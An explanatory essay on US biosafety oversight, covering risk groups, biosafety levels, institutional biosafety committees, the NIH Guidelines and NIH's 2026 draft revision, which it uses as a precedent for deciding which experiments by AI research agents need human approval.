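# Biosafety committees and hazard-tiered laboratory approvals as precedents for AI research agents

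## What are biosafety levels and committees, and why compare them with AI research?

Biosafety is the practice of keeping dangerous biological material inside the laboratory where people study it. Laboratories in the United States match their precautions to the harm the work could do. A student growing baker's yeast needs an open bench, a sink and some training, while a team studying Ebola virus works in air-supplied suits behind airlocks. Many experiments also need approval from a committee at the researcher's own institution before they start.

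The arrangement dates from the mid-1970s, when molecular biologists had learned to join DNA from different species but could not yet tell how dangerous the products might be. AI companies now face a similar problem. Some AI systems plan and run experiments themselves, and their developers have to decide which of those experiments a person should approve first. Biologists have sorted experiments by hazard for about fifty years, so their record is an obvious place to look for help, even though microbes and computing jobs seem to have little in common.

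### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Risk groups rank biological agents (bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites) by the disease they cause and by how well medicine can prevent or treat it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, publishes a ranking in its Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules. In the current edition (NIH, 2024), Risk Group 1 (RG1) agents have no link to disease in healthy adults. RG2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. RG3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist. RG4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no vaccine or treatment. The ranking is based only on healthy adults, so it leaves out the extra danger to people who are pregnant or have weakened immune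 systems.

Containment means the barriers that keep a hazard inside the laboratory. These can be physical, such as an airlock, biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outdoors, or procedural, such as careful technique. A biosafety level (BSL-1 to BSL-4) is a set of facilities, equipment and practices that provides a given degree of containment. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

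The table draws on two summaries of the standard American biosafety manual. One is *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), which the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress. The other is *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. The baker's yeast example comes from Michigan Tech's *Biosafety Levels for Management of Biological Organisms*, and the *Staphylococcus aureus* example comes from a training lesson by the CDC, the federal public health agency.

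| Level | Work it suits | Typical precautions | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Open benches, hand-washing, gloves, no food or drink | Baker's yeast |
| BSL-2 | Agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Restricted access; a ventilated safety cabinet for any step that could splash or throw droplets into the air | *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections |
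| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when someone inhales them | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows into the room, a cabinet for all work with infectious material | The tuberculosis bacterium |
| BSL-4 | Agents that spread through the air in laboratories and often kill, with no vaccine or treatment | Airlocks, a sealed room, air-supplied suits, a shower on the way out | Ebola virus |

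Risk groups (RG) and biosafety levels (BSL) both run from 1 to 4, and the two numbers often match, but the risk group describes the organism and the biosafety level describes the work done with it. Dengue virus, for example, is an RG2 agent that a laboratory may grow in culture at BSL-2, but NIH recommends a higher level once researchers inject it into animals or study how it spreads. For HIV, BSL-2 is enough for handling blood samples from infected patients. A laboratory that concentrates the virus or grows research quantities of it stays in a BSL-2 room but adopts BSL-3 practices and equipment, and industrial volumes require a BSL-3 facility. The precautions differ because the chance that somebody becomes infected depends on the amount of virus and how it is handled.

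Genetic changes to the agent can also make its biosafety level differ from its risk group. A strain that has permanently lost what made it virulent may qualify for a lower level than its parent, and a strain known to be more dangerous may need a higher one. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which sets out a draft replacement for the Guidelines, calls the two scales "related but not equivalent" and asks the public whether risk groups remain a useful starting point, particularly when researchers modify the agent.

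### The investigator and the committee

The principal investigator (PI) is the researcher responsible for a project and, under the Guidelines, makes the first assessment of its risk. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews, approves and oversees the institution's work with biological hazards. The committee's role depends on the experiment, since NIH sorts experiments into six categories, ranging from those that need the NIH director's approval to those that are completely exempt.

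Risk assessment benefits from a second opinion because it is, in NIH's words, "ultimately a subjective process", and the PI, who makes the first assessment, wants the experiment to happen. Where the Guidelines require committee approval, the IBC must agree with both the assessment and the resulting biosafety level. Neither the PI nor the committee can just look up the answer. The manual behind the table above, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, and its foreword acknowledges that no single document could list every combination of risk and precaution. Its editors ask readers to assess each protocol (the written plan for an experiment) separately.

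Most of this oversight depends on funding conditions. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2024 that the United States has no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties, except for a federal programme covering a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. An institution that takes NIH money for genetic research must accept the Guidelines as a condition of the grant, and they then apply to all its genetic research, including projects funded by others. Research at a company with no federal funding generally falls outside the federal policies. This gap matters for the comparison with AI because private companies do much of the AI research.

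The current Guidelines also cover less than the word "biosafety" suggests. They apply to recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that researchers have joined together or manufactured, and to organisms that contain them. They do not cover studies of unaltered natural pathogens, although many institutions send such work to their IBCs anyway. NIH (2026) proposes a draft that would widen the scope to biohazards generally, including natural disease-causing agents, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that spread disease). The agency released the draft in August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The 2024 Guidelines remain in force until NIH adopts a final version.

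### Asilomar and the first Guidelines

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The following February an international group met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead behind suitable barriers and that some of it should wait. Their governing principle was that the effectiveness of containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". They described four grades of risk (minimal, low, moderate and high) and set working conditions for each. Minimal risk required laboratory coats, prompt disinfection and no eating or smoking. High risk required airlocks,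 a shower at every exit and treatment of all air and waste leaving the room.

They then assigned types of experiment to the grades. If two bacteria already swap genes in nature, joining their DNA in a laboratory adds little new, so the work could proceed under minimal-risk conditions. DNA from a mammal might carry hidden viruses able to infect people, so experiments with random fragments of it needed both a moderate-risk facility and a bacterial host that could barely grow outside the laboratory. The group strongly emphasized such weakened hosts, which it thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. It also insisted that researchers test rigorously that a host was really weakened before relying on it.

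Three kinds of experiment were to wait because no available containment seemed good enough: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than 10 litres that could make a harmful product.

The ten-litre line limited size within a scheme built around hazard. Berg and colleagues reasoned that a large operation is riskier than a small one of the same kind, so they treated scale as one factor in risk. The contents of a culture still mattered, because the deferral applied only to large cultures whose products might harm people, animals or plants.

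The organisers expected estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first". They acknowledged that they had almost no data on whether laboratory bacteria could survive in the wild, let alone on whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. So they proposed to begin with stricter protection than might prove necessary, treat every assignment as interim, and move experiments up or down the scale as evidence came in. Individual investigators also had to judge whether special circumstances called for more containment than the scheme suggested.

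NIH turned these proposals into rules, issuing the first version of its Guidelines in 1976 and requiring institutions it funded to set up local committees, the forerunners of today's IBCs. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the meeting's containment guidelines were the model for NIH's own, although people still dispute the wider lessons of the event. Revision has continued ever since, as the organisers wanted. In *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*, Bhattacharya (2025), writing as NIH director, said that some common, low-risk recombinant techniques may no longer warrant the oversight they once received, and called for a wider framework to deal with dangers that do not come from recombinant DNA.

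### AI research agents and the two ways to sort their experiments

An AI research agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and run experiments with limited human direction. Its tools may include a programming environment, a computer cluster or the instruments of an automated laboratory. In a typical computing experiment, the agent writes code, trains or tests a model, reads the results and decides what to try next. It may repeat this cycle many times before a person reviews its work. A person can stop a harmful experiment beforehand only if the agent has to ask permission, but asking at every step would remove most of the agent's benefit to its developer. The developer therefore needs a rule for which experiments require approval.

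One kind of rule is a cost limit, which requires approval for experiments that exceed a set amount of money or computing time. For example, a company might let its agents start any job below $5,000 but require a manager to approve more expensive ones. Software can estimate the cost before the job begins, without anyone having to judge the experiment's purpose.

The other kind of rule uses hazard tiers, which are classes of experiments that share an approval route because they could do similar harm. The same imaginary company might require approval for every experiment that trains a model to break into computer systems, whether it costs $50 or $500,000. To apply this kind of rule, a person or program has to judge what an experiment could lead to, and NIH calls that kind of judgement subjective even for microbes with a long medical history.

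Biosafety takes the second approach. NIH's approval categories depend on the organism, the genes and the procedure, not on the price of the experiment. The question is what we can learn from fifty years of hazard-tiered approval about approving experiments run by AI systems.

Any answer to this question is an argument by analogy, and the analogy needs testing. In its favor, the scientists at Asilomar had to set rules for a new technique before they could measure its dangers. They chose to rank the risks roughly, start with strict rules, and revise them regularly. This method did not depend on anything specific to DNA. But they could draw on an existing federal classification of disease agents, which was based on many years of observed illness. Whether anyone can draw up a comparable list for AI experiments is an open question.

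Biosafety and AI research also differ in who does the work. NIH wrote its rules for a human investigator who understands the experiment, trains the staff and answers for mistakes, and for a committee that reads plans written at a human pace, whereas an AI company may have thousands of agents working at once. The 2026 draft mentions artificial intelligence as a means of designing new organisms, but assigns the duties to investigators, committees and institutions.

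Safety rules for AI can also rank either the model or the work it does. The AI company Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels but tied them to a model's capabilities. In that respect they are closer to risk groups, which classify the organism rather than the work done with it. A rule about an AI agent's experiments has to classify the work, as a biosafety level does. The dengue and HIV examples suggest that ranking the model cannot replace ranking the work, since the same model could tidy a data set and then train another model to attack computer networks.

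## How does a laboratory experiment get its approval level?

Before starting an experiment, researchers in a laboratory that follows the NIH Guidelines must determine how much containment it needs and who must approve it. The containment level comes from a risk assessment, and the approval route depends on which of NIH's listed types of experiment the work belongs to. As a result, some BSL-1 experiments need a committee's approval and others need no approval, even though they share a containment level. NIH's 2026 draft would replace the list of experiment types.

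### From the organism to the containment level

The assessment begins when the PI looks up the organism's risk group (RG) in Appendix B of the Guidelines, where NIH lists known disease agents, often by strain. Junin virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, is in RG4, but its weakened vaccine strain is in RG2. The plague bacterium is in RG3, except for strains that lack particular stretches of DNA. Some entries don't match the disease's reputation. Rabies virus is in RG2, presumably because prompt vaccination after a bite prevents the disease.

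The groups also roughly reflect the risk of spread. NIH describes RG3 agents as a high risk to the individual but a low risk to the community, and RG4 agents as a high risk to both. Its 2026 draft lists the considerations more fully: how often the disease kills, how small a dose infects, how easily the agent spreads and survives outdoors, how much immunity people already have, and how heavily an outbreak would burden hospitals.

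The PI then considers any genetic modification, starting from the risks of the parent organism. A common modification is moving a piece of a pathogen's DNA into a harmless bacterium, which is usually safer than altering the pathogen itself. If the DNA comes from an RG2 or RG3 agent, NIH allows the work at BSL-2. If it comes from an RG4 agent, the researchers must work at BSL-4 unless they have demonstrated that the piece is totally and irreversibly defective, in which case BSL-2 is enough.

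Influenza has its own rule for viruses that combine strains. Its genes sit on separate segments, which researchers can mix between strains, and the mixed virus takes the containment level that matches the risk group of the parent that supplied most of them. NIH makes an exception for the 1918 pandemic strain, from which a single gene is enough to require an enhanced form of BSL-3. Viruses with a minority of segments from certain highly pathogenic H5N1 bird flu strains also start at enhanced BSL-3. An IBC may decide that BSL-2 is safe for these viruses, but it should look for evidence in at least two animal species that the new virus multiplies less and does less harm than its H5N1 parent.

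Investigators next consider what people will do with the organism. A needle can inject it into a worker's hand, some procedures produce aerosols (droplets fine enough to breathe in), and infected animals can bite or scratch. A large culture puts more of the organism in one place. NIH asks investigators to compare these hazards with the ways the organism infects people, because aerosols matter most when it is a respiratory virus.

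The resulting containment level can vary for a single agent, depending on the strain and the experiment. Genetic work on the yellow fever vaccine strain, an RG2 agent, usually takes place at BSL-2, while the same work on the natural virus, an RG3 agent, usually takes place at BSL-3. NIH recommends even higher containment when researchers inject the natural virus into animals or study how it spreads.

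The four levels allow some flexibility. A team working with a respiratory virus might stay in a BSL-2 room and add respirators. In plant research, a biological barrier can sometimes replace a physical one. For example, if a virus can spread only by insect, keeping the insect out of the greenhouse may lower the required level by one. NIH lists the factors to consider but doesn't score or weight them, so two competent committees could assess the same protocol and choose different levels.

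### The approval ladder now in force

NIH sorts experiments with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA into six classes, described in Sections III-A to III-F of the Guidelines. The table compares these classes with the 2026 draft. NIH's published comparison of the old and new rules does not match them section by section, so the last column is an interpretation of the draft's wording.

| Section | Who must agree | What it covers | Likely place in the 2026 draft |
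|---|---|---|---|
| III-A | NIH director and IBC, before the start | Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could compromise the control of disease | Full IBC in most cases |
| III-B | NIH's Office of Science Policy and IBC, before the start | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | Full IBC for toxins on the federal select-agent list; possibly delegated review for others |
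| III-C | IBC and any other required authorities, before the start | Transferring recombinant or synthetic genetic material into people | Full IBC if the product can shed, replicate or insert itself into the genome, or needs riskier handling |
| III-D | IBC, before the start | Modifying RG2, RG3 or RG4 agents; much work with modified animals and plants; cultures above 10 litres | Mostly full IBC; plants drop out |
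| III-E | Nobody before the start; the PI notifies the IBC as work begins, and the IBC reviews it afterwards | Creating modified mice or rats that need only BSL-1; experiments that no other section covers | Mostly delegated review |
| III-F | Nobody | Many experiments with standard laboratory strains of *E. coli* or yeast | Delegated review, if the draft covers them at all |

Approval under III-A, the top level, is slow by design. NIH publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, takes comments for at least 15 days, and then sets the containment conditions itself. A later experiment that NIH staff judge equivalent can go through III-B instead, which does not require the director's review. A III-A approval therefore serves as a precedent, provided that no new information has changed the safety assessment.

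Summaries of III-A can easily omit the condition about disease control. MTSU, a university in Tennessee, gives its investigators a form that summarises III-A as any deliberate transfer of a drug resistance trait to microbes not known to acquire it naturally. The form tells readers to check the full text, but a PI who read only the summary could seek the NIH director's approval for experiments that do not need it under the Guidelines.

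Section III-B is one of the few places where a measurement determines the approval route. It applies to toxins that kill half of the test animals at a dose below 100 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight, such as botulinum and tetanus toxins. NIH also uses a measurement for viruses in cell culture. If the cells contain less than half of a virus's genome, the experiment is usually exempt. If they contain up to two-thirds, and nothing in the cells supplies the missing functions, the PI can start work as soon as they notify the committee. Work with an infectious virus needs the committee's approval first. The fraction is a rough measure of whether the virus could still reproduce, which is the committee's concern.

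When an experiment fits several sections, the rules of III-A, III-B and III-C take priority over all the others, and an exemption under III-F takes priority over III-D and III-E. Cloning a botulinum toxin gene in an exempt strain of *E. coli* is therefore not exempt.

Any experiment that the other sections don't cover falls into III-E, at BSL-1, and can begin as soon as the PI files the paperwork. This default is lenient for a safety system, but it is tolerable because III-D already covers genetic work on recognised pathogens, so the remaining material should be mostly harmless.

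### NIH's draft of August 2026

NIH proposes three categories of oversight in place of the six sections. The highest requires approval from both NIH and the IBC. It covers emerging, novel or animal-borne agents that have neither a risk group nor a recommended containment level in the federal biosafety manual. It also covers first requests to handle an RG3 or RG4 agent at a lower level than usual, and first requests to take gene drive organisms below BSL-2. (A gene drive is a genetic element that spreads through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow.)

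The middle category requires approval from the full IBC. It covers work with natural RG3 and RG4 agents, most genetically modified organisms, prions, and the toxins on the federal select-agent list, as well as clinical studies that give people certain biohazards. Research within the policy's scope that isn't listed in any category also goes to the full committee.

In the third category, one member or a small group may approve the work on the committee's behalf, though the current Guidelines do not permit this. NIH lists natural Risk Group 2 agents, modified Risk Group 1 agents, transgenic organisms (those carrying introduced genes) at Biosafety Level 1, well-characterised cell lines and less dangerous toxins in this category.

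NIH presents the draft as a way to remove red tape from low-risk research, and for some experiments it would. Work with plasmids, small loops of DNA that carry genes into cells, could go to a single reviewer when the genes are low-risk. Other researchers would wait longer than they do now. A researcher creating modified mice at BSL-1 can currently start on the day she notifies the committee, but under the draft at least one reviewer would have to approve first. Experiments that the current rules don't name fall under III-E, which requires only notice at the start. The draft has no such category and would send unnamed experiments to the full committee.

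NIH now reviews transfers of drug resistance and the cloning of potent toxins, but neither appears in the draft's highest category. NIH would instead review work on agents that nobody has classified and requests for weaker containment. This seems a sensible use of a national reviewer, since local committees can learn to judge familiar hazards but have little information about new ones. However, it would remove a federal check on some experiments with obvious potential for harm. The separate federal policy on dangerous gain-of-function research may cover some of them, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page that collects the agency's rules, states that projects already identified as possible dangerous gain-of-function research remain paused.

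None of this is in force. NIH planned to publish the final policy in the fall, according to its slides for a public meeting in February, *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and in late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for researchers, still showed the draft as under consideration. NIH intends the new rules to apply six months after it publishes them, so even a final policy issued in December 2026 would leave the current Guidelines in force until June 2027.

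### Technique or hazard as the trigger

Whether the current Guidelines apply depends on the technique researchers use. For example, a laboratory might grow the tuberculosis bacterium to test a new drug against it. If the bacterium is unmodified, the work is outside the Guidelines. If the researchers first add a gene that makes the bacterium glow, so that they can see which cells survive, the experiment falls under III-D and must wait for the IBC's approval. The glowing bacterium is probably no more dangerous to inhale than the original.

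Even a researcher who joins DNA from two harmless microbes may have to register the experiment under Section III-E of the NIH Guidelines, because NIH exempts only certain hosts and combinations. This requirement made more sense in the 1970s, when scientists did not yet know how risky gene-splicing itself was.

In its February slides, NIH called the current scope "technique-based" and the planned one "risk-based", and noted that biosafety risks do not depend only on the technique. ABSA (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, gave similar advice in March. It asked for oversight of natural agents in Risk Group 2 and above, lighter treatment of well-understood low-risk work, and one framework for biological risk assessment regardless of funding source. It also asked to keep the risk groups because biologists around the world understand them.

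The draft follows much of this advice. NIH oversight would cover the natural agents, toxins and prions mentioned in Section 1, as well as genetically modified cells and organisms, wherever the research poses a known or potential risk to human health. It would still apply only to institutions that take NIH money, so the draft doesn't meet ABSA's request for a framework independent of funding.

Genetic modification is still one of the ways an experiment can fall within the draft's scope, but NIH now defines modification by its result, a stable change in the genome, as well as by the tools of genetic engineering. The change may come from radiation, chemicals, mixing virus segments, or passaging, which means growing a microbe through many rounds so that it adapts. A researcher could in principle make a pathogen more dangerous by passaging alone, without joining any DNA, and the current Guidelines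 would not apply.

The new scope is narrower in one respect. NIH would stop covering modified plants, and plant diseases that do not affect people, because the draft concerns human health. Some of that research currently needs an IBC's approval before it starts.

A technique trigger has a practical advantage, because a PI knows for certain whether she has joined two pieces of DNA. Whether a project poses a "potential risk to human health" is open to argument, and the draft is already unclear about some agents. NIH defines a biological agent as a microbe that causes human disease, but its list for delegated review includes modified "RG1 biological agents", and RG1 agents are not linked to disease in healthy adults. An institution could conclude that harmless laboratory bacteria are outside the policy, or that every experiment with them now needs a reviewer. NIH has asked for comments on the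 definition of biohazards, so the final version may resolve this.

European law, like the American system, applies when researchers use genetic modification, but it classifies the activity as a whole. EU Directive 2009/41/EC and the UK's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 divide work with genetically modified microorganisms into class 1 (no or negligible risk), class 2 (low risk), class 3 (moderate risk) and class 4 (high risk). The researcher assesses which containment level the activity needs. That level determines the class, and the class determines the approval route, whereas the American system decides containment and approval separately. Work in classes 3 and 4 cannot begin until the national authority consents, while class 1 work needs no separate notification once the authority has been told about the premises. Natural pathogens come under other laws.

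### Agents that nobody has classified

Any list of hazards will be out of date as soon as somebody finds or makes a new hazard. NIH concedes in the Guidelines that they "will never be complete or final", and it includes several rules on what researchers should assume until the list is updated.

If an agent is absent from the lists for Risk Groups (RG) 2, 3 and 4, the principal investigator may not treat it as RG1 by default. She has to assess it from its known and suspected properties and its relationship to listed agents. NIH has classified one kind of unknown agent in advance. The RG4 list ends with "hemorrhagic fever viruses as yet undefined", so a new virus of that kind starts in RG4 and moves to a lower group only if the evidence supports it.

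Under the current rules, a PI can ask NIH to set the containment for an experiment that the Guidelines do not cover. Under the draft, the IBC could not approve research on an emerging, novel or zoonotic agent until NIH had authorised it, if the federal manual gives the agent neither a risk group nor a containment level. NIH calls an agent emerging if it has been newly identified in nature, novel if it was deliberately designed and does not exist in nature, and zoonotic if there is reasonable suspicion that it can pass from animals to people and make them ill.

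Designed organisms are harder to assess because they may have no obvious parent organism to start from. One might combine sequences from five sources, each harmless in its usual setting. Researchers should first assume that every sequence will do what it did in its original host. For example, they should treat a gene that helps a pathogen invade cells as an invasion gene in any new organism until someone shows otherwise. They also consider the highest risk group among the sources, how much of the genome each source contributed, and what each sequence is for.

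That assumption can also understate the risk, because sequences may do something together that none did alone. The current Guidelines warn about such combinations but require only two levels of analysis, the risk groups of the sources and the functions of the sequences. The draft adds a third, the probability that the sequences will reinforce one another. NIH does not explain how to estimate that probability, and there may be no data for a truly new combination. The advice is to consider a higher containment level until further assessment is possible.

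Gene drives get similar treatment. The organism carrying the drive may be harmless to people, but an escaped drive could spread through a wild population with effects that are hard to predict. NIH therefore requires at least BSL-2 now and would keep that minimum, subject to the requests for lower containment described earlier. This uncertainty raises the level even though nobody has shown that the organism causes disease.

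These defaults only help if someone recognises that the organism is unfamiliar. A PI who wrongly matches a new organism to a listed one will apply the wrong rules without realising it. The committee's independent assessment is the main protection against that mistake.

### Four experiments and their price

The experiments in this table are invented and deliberately generic. The containment levels are the usual ones for such experiments, but a real committee could raise or lower them.

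| Experiment | Containment | Current Guidelines | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a gene for a glowing protein into a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, in a small flask | BSL-1 | III-F: exempt | Delegated review, if in scope |
| Create a line of genetically modified mice that needs only basic precautions | BSL-1 | III-E: notice at the start | Delegated review |
| Put the glowing-protein gene into the tuberculosis bacterium | BSL-3 | III-D: IBC approval first | Full IBC |
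| Grow an unmodified, newly identified virus from sick patients, with no risk group or recommended level | No listed level; NIH would decide under the draft | Outside the Guidelines | NIH and IBC |

The first and third experiments use the same gene for the same purpose but differ in the organism that receives it. The fourth experiment's treatment changes the most between the two systems. It is arguably the most worrying of the four, but the Guidelines don't cover it because nobody has altered the virus, though other federal rules might apply to it now. Under the draft, it would need the highest approval available.

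Suppose the mice cost $200,000 to create and house, and the tuberculosis experiment costs $3,000. The imaginary AI company in Section 1, which required a manager's approval above $5,000, would hold the mouse project for approval and let the tuberculosis work begin. Under the Guidelines, the mouse project can start the day the PI files her notice, while the tuberculosis project has to wait for the committee. Cost doesn't affect a project's place on either of NIH's ladders.

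Funding determines whether an institution comes under the rules, but it does not change an experiment's approval level. For a III-D experiment, NIH requires the PI to register the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the host and the vehicle that carries the DNA into it, any protein the researchers intend the foreign gene to make, and the containment conditions. The PI does not have to register a budget. NIH would likewise apply the draft to the research it supports "regardless of NIH funding level".

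The closest thing to a cost limit in the Guidelines is the ten-litre limit on culture volume. If the team with the glowing *E. coli* scaled up from a flask to a 50-litre tank, it would lose its exemption and need the committee's approval before starting. If it spent the same money on a better microscope, it would remain exempt, because the Guidelines limit volume as one factor in risk, as at Asilomar. The draft drops the ten-litre limit from its approval categories and treats large volumes as one of the manipulations that the investigator and the committee have to assess.

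## Who approves the experiment, and who checks it afterwards?

Under both the current Guidelines and the 2026 draft, the institution's committee must approve the tuberculosis experiment in Section 2, but NIH does not have to review the plan. The same institution then inspects the laboratory, approves changes and investigates accidents. NIH mostly becomes involved when someone reports a serious incident or asks for weaker containment.

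### From the investigator to the committee

After assessing the risk, the PI proposes a containment level (BSL-3 in this case), chooses the laboratory techniques and submits the protocol to the IBC. The committee assesses the level independently, and NIH also requires it to consider the rooms, the procedures and the staff's training. It could therefore agree that BSL-3 is right and still reject the project because the staff have never worked in a BSL-3 laboratory. The draft keeps both duties.

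The IBC must review the PI's judgements for work under Sections III-A to III-E, but if she concludes that her experiment is exempt under III-F, the lowest tier, the current Guidelines do not require anyone to check. Some institutions check anyway. Under UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures*, the biological safety officer (BSO), a staff member who inspects laboratories and advises researchers and the committee, confirms that a project can skip full committee review. A designated reviewer then examines it. NIH's draft would require a similar check for modified RG1 agents, if they turn out to be in scope.

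### Who sits on the committee

An IBC has at least five members, who must together have the expertise to judge the institution's research. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. For these members, NIH suggests local health officials, members of local government or people active in environmental causes. For some animal work, the committee must also include an expert in animal containment. NIH currently recommends that one member represent the laboratory's technical staff, who are often closest to the hazard, but the draft omits this recommendation.

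The tuberculosis laboratory must also have a biological safety officer (BSO), who sits on the committee. The current Guidelines require one for work at BSL-3 or BSL-4, for cultures above ten litres and for gene drive organisms. The BSO reports violations to the committee and investigates accidents. NIH's draft would drop the ten-litre condition and require an institution without a BSO to give the same duties to another official.

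Members may not help review a project that they work on, expect to work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions. The draft extends this rule to any other conflict of interest. At companies that follow the Guidelines voluntarily, NIH currently lets employees with a direct financial interest in a project review it if they have no part in the work, but unaffiliated members with such an interest may not review it. NIH presumably makes this exception for employees because almost everyone at a small company has a financial interest in its research.

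These rules do not guarantee that an outsider is present for the vote. In its *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, NIH lets each institution set its own quorum (the number of members who must be present to do business) and only recommends including an unaffiliated member. A five-person committee that requires a simple majority could approve the tuberculosis experiment with only three employees present. In the draft, NIH still only recommends including an unaffiliated member, and would let members who have stepped aside because of a conflict of interest count towards the quorum.

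### Meetings and public minutes

The committee must meet in person, by telephone, or by video, because NIH does not accept votes by email. An email exchange would not produce proper minutes or let the public attend. Institutions can still use email to circulate protocols and collect comments before the meeting.

NIH does not set a minimum number of meetings, and practice varies widely. The University of Florida's *2025 Meeting Minutes* lists two meetings a month from June to December. James Madison University schedules meetings only when researchers have submitted protocols, and holds none in summer. A protocol submitted in June could get through the Florida committee in weeks but would wait until autumn at James Madison.

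Institutions must publish the minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held since 1 June 2025. Before that, they only had to provide minutes on request. NIH announced the change in its *Implementation Update* (2025) and said it also plans to publish the names and roles of all committee members. The minutes must give the PI's name, the project's title, the section of the Guidelines it falls under and its containment conditions, and they must stay online for at least five years. Institutions may remove trade secrets and details that would compromise security, but not the names of PIs or the biological agents they use if these are already widely available.

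NIH's draft would require every institution to use the same template to record the number of votes for and against, the main points of discussion and the committee's reasons. A common format would make it easier to compare how two committees treated similar experiments. However, publishing the minutes would come too late to stop an experiment from starting, because the committee usually approves them at its next meeting, by which time the researchers may have been working for weeks.

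### Conditions, changes and renewal

A committee can approve a protocol with conditions. In the draft template, NIH asks for a formal way to verify that the researchers have met them, such as having the biosafety officer check that all the safety cabinets have current certificates before work begins. In another NIH example, the committee requires BSL-2 while researchers inject mice with a modified virus and for 72 hours afterwards, then allows BSL-1 for housing the animals. The committee reviewing the tuberculosis project might likewise approve work in culture flasks but require a further submission before the team infects any animals.

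If the PI wants to change an approved experiment, she has to go back to the committee. The NIH Guidelines give a new source of DNA or a new host as examples. Under the draft, she would need approval for changes that could affect the original safety assessment, and one reviewer could approve minor ones. Swapping a green glowing protein for a red one would probably make no difference to safety, while spraying the bacteria into the air to infect mice obviously would. For changes between those extremes, the PI has to recognise that a change matters before anyone else hears about it.

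Current approvals have no fixed expiry date, although IBCs must review ongoing research periodically. Under the draft, an approval would last no more than three years. The PI would then submit a new registration, and the committee would review the project from the beginning. This could catch a project that has drifted through small amendments, each harmless on its own.

The biological safety officer (BSO) inspects the laboratory in the meantime. NIH requires periodic inspections but does not fix their frequency. One Veterans Affairs medical centre promises quarterly safety inspections on its *Biosafety Committee* page. Under the current Guidelines, NIH is also responsible for inspecting BSL-4 facilities periodically, and other laboratories when it considers this necessary. The draft does not list inspections among NIH's own duties, and relies on the BSO and the committee to check that researchers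 keep to their approval conditions.

### Delegated review

The draft would introduce delegated review, which would let one committee member or a small group approve the lower-risk work listed in Section 2. NIH would also allow delegated review for experiments with viruses that can neither reproduce nor insert themselves into a genome, if the genes they carry are low-risk.

The reviewer could refer any case to the full committee. NIH gives no test for when to do so beyond "as necessary", so she would have to notice when a routine-looking protocol is unusual. She would have to notify the committee of each approval when she grants it, and the committee would receive a full report at its next meeting to include in the public minutes. Members could then question a decision or spot a reviewer who approves too readily. But the research could already have started, so delegation would replace some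 of the committee's advance approvals with checks afterwards.

The tuberculosis experiment would not qualify, because it modifies an RG3 agent. Most work with modified RG2 agents would not qualify either. ABSA International (2026) asked for broader delegation before NIH published the draft. It proposed that each committee's charter define which moderate-risk projects a designated member can approve, based on the available expertise and the institution's research. Work with RG2 agents or procedures that the institution rarely reviews would go to the full committee. NIH instead proposed one national list, which is easier to enforce but does not vary with a committee's familiarity with the work.

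### Who may lower containment

If the tuberculosis team obtains a strain that has permanently lost its ability to cause disease, it might want to move the work from BSL-3 to an ordinary BSL-2 laboratory. In its comparison of the current rules with the draft, NIH states that committees must currently obtain NIH approval before lowering containment for any project. Under the Guidelines themselves, however, an IBC can lower the level without NIH approval for certain experiments that clone a pathogen's DNA into a harmless microbe, and for some of the influenza viruses described in Section 2.

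Under the draft, the full committee could lower containment for RG2 agents. For an RG3 or RG4 agent, the committee's chair or the BSO would send the first request to NIH. The request would describe the modified agent and the planned experiments, and include the committee's risk assessment and any data showing that the agent is weaker. NIH would publish the requests it approves. For research that NIH had already approved at a lower containment level, the full committee could decide without going back to NIH.

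NIH explains its role in such decisions only in general terms, as a response to higher risk or uncertainty, but there is a good argument for the division. Whether a strain has lost its ability to cause disease does not depend on which university is using it, so a national agency can examine the evidence once for everyone. Whether the staff of a particular BSL-2 laboratory can handle the strain safely is a local matter. The national decision also deserves more scrutiny because other committees will rely on it, and a mistake could affect many laboratories.

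An anonymous respondent to an ABSA International survey had asked for a database of research that NIH has reviewed and found safe, so that institutions would not have to keep requesting the same approval. Publishing the decisions would largely meet that request, but NIH does not explain how closely a later experiment must resemble the one it approved. Evidence that a weakened strain is safe in a flask might not show that it is safe to spray into the air, and the local committee would have to recognise the difference.

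### When something goes wrong

Suppose a worker drops a tube of the bacteria outside the safety cabinet. Because this is a potential exposure at BSL-3, current rules require the institution to notify NIH immediately (NIH, *FAQs on Incident Reporting*, 2022). Other significant accidents, problems and violations generally must be reported within 30 days. The draft would require notice of listed serious incidents within 24 hours, followed by a full report within 30 days.

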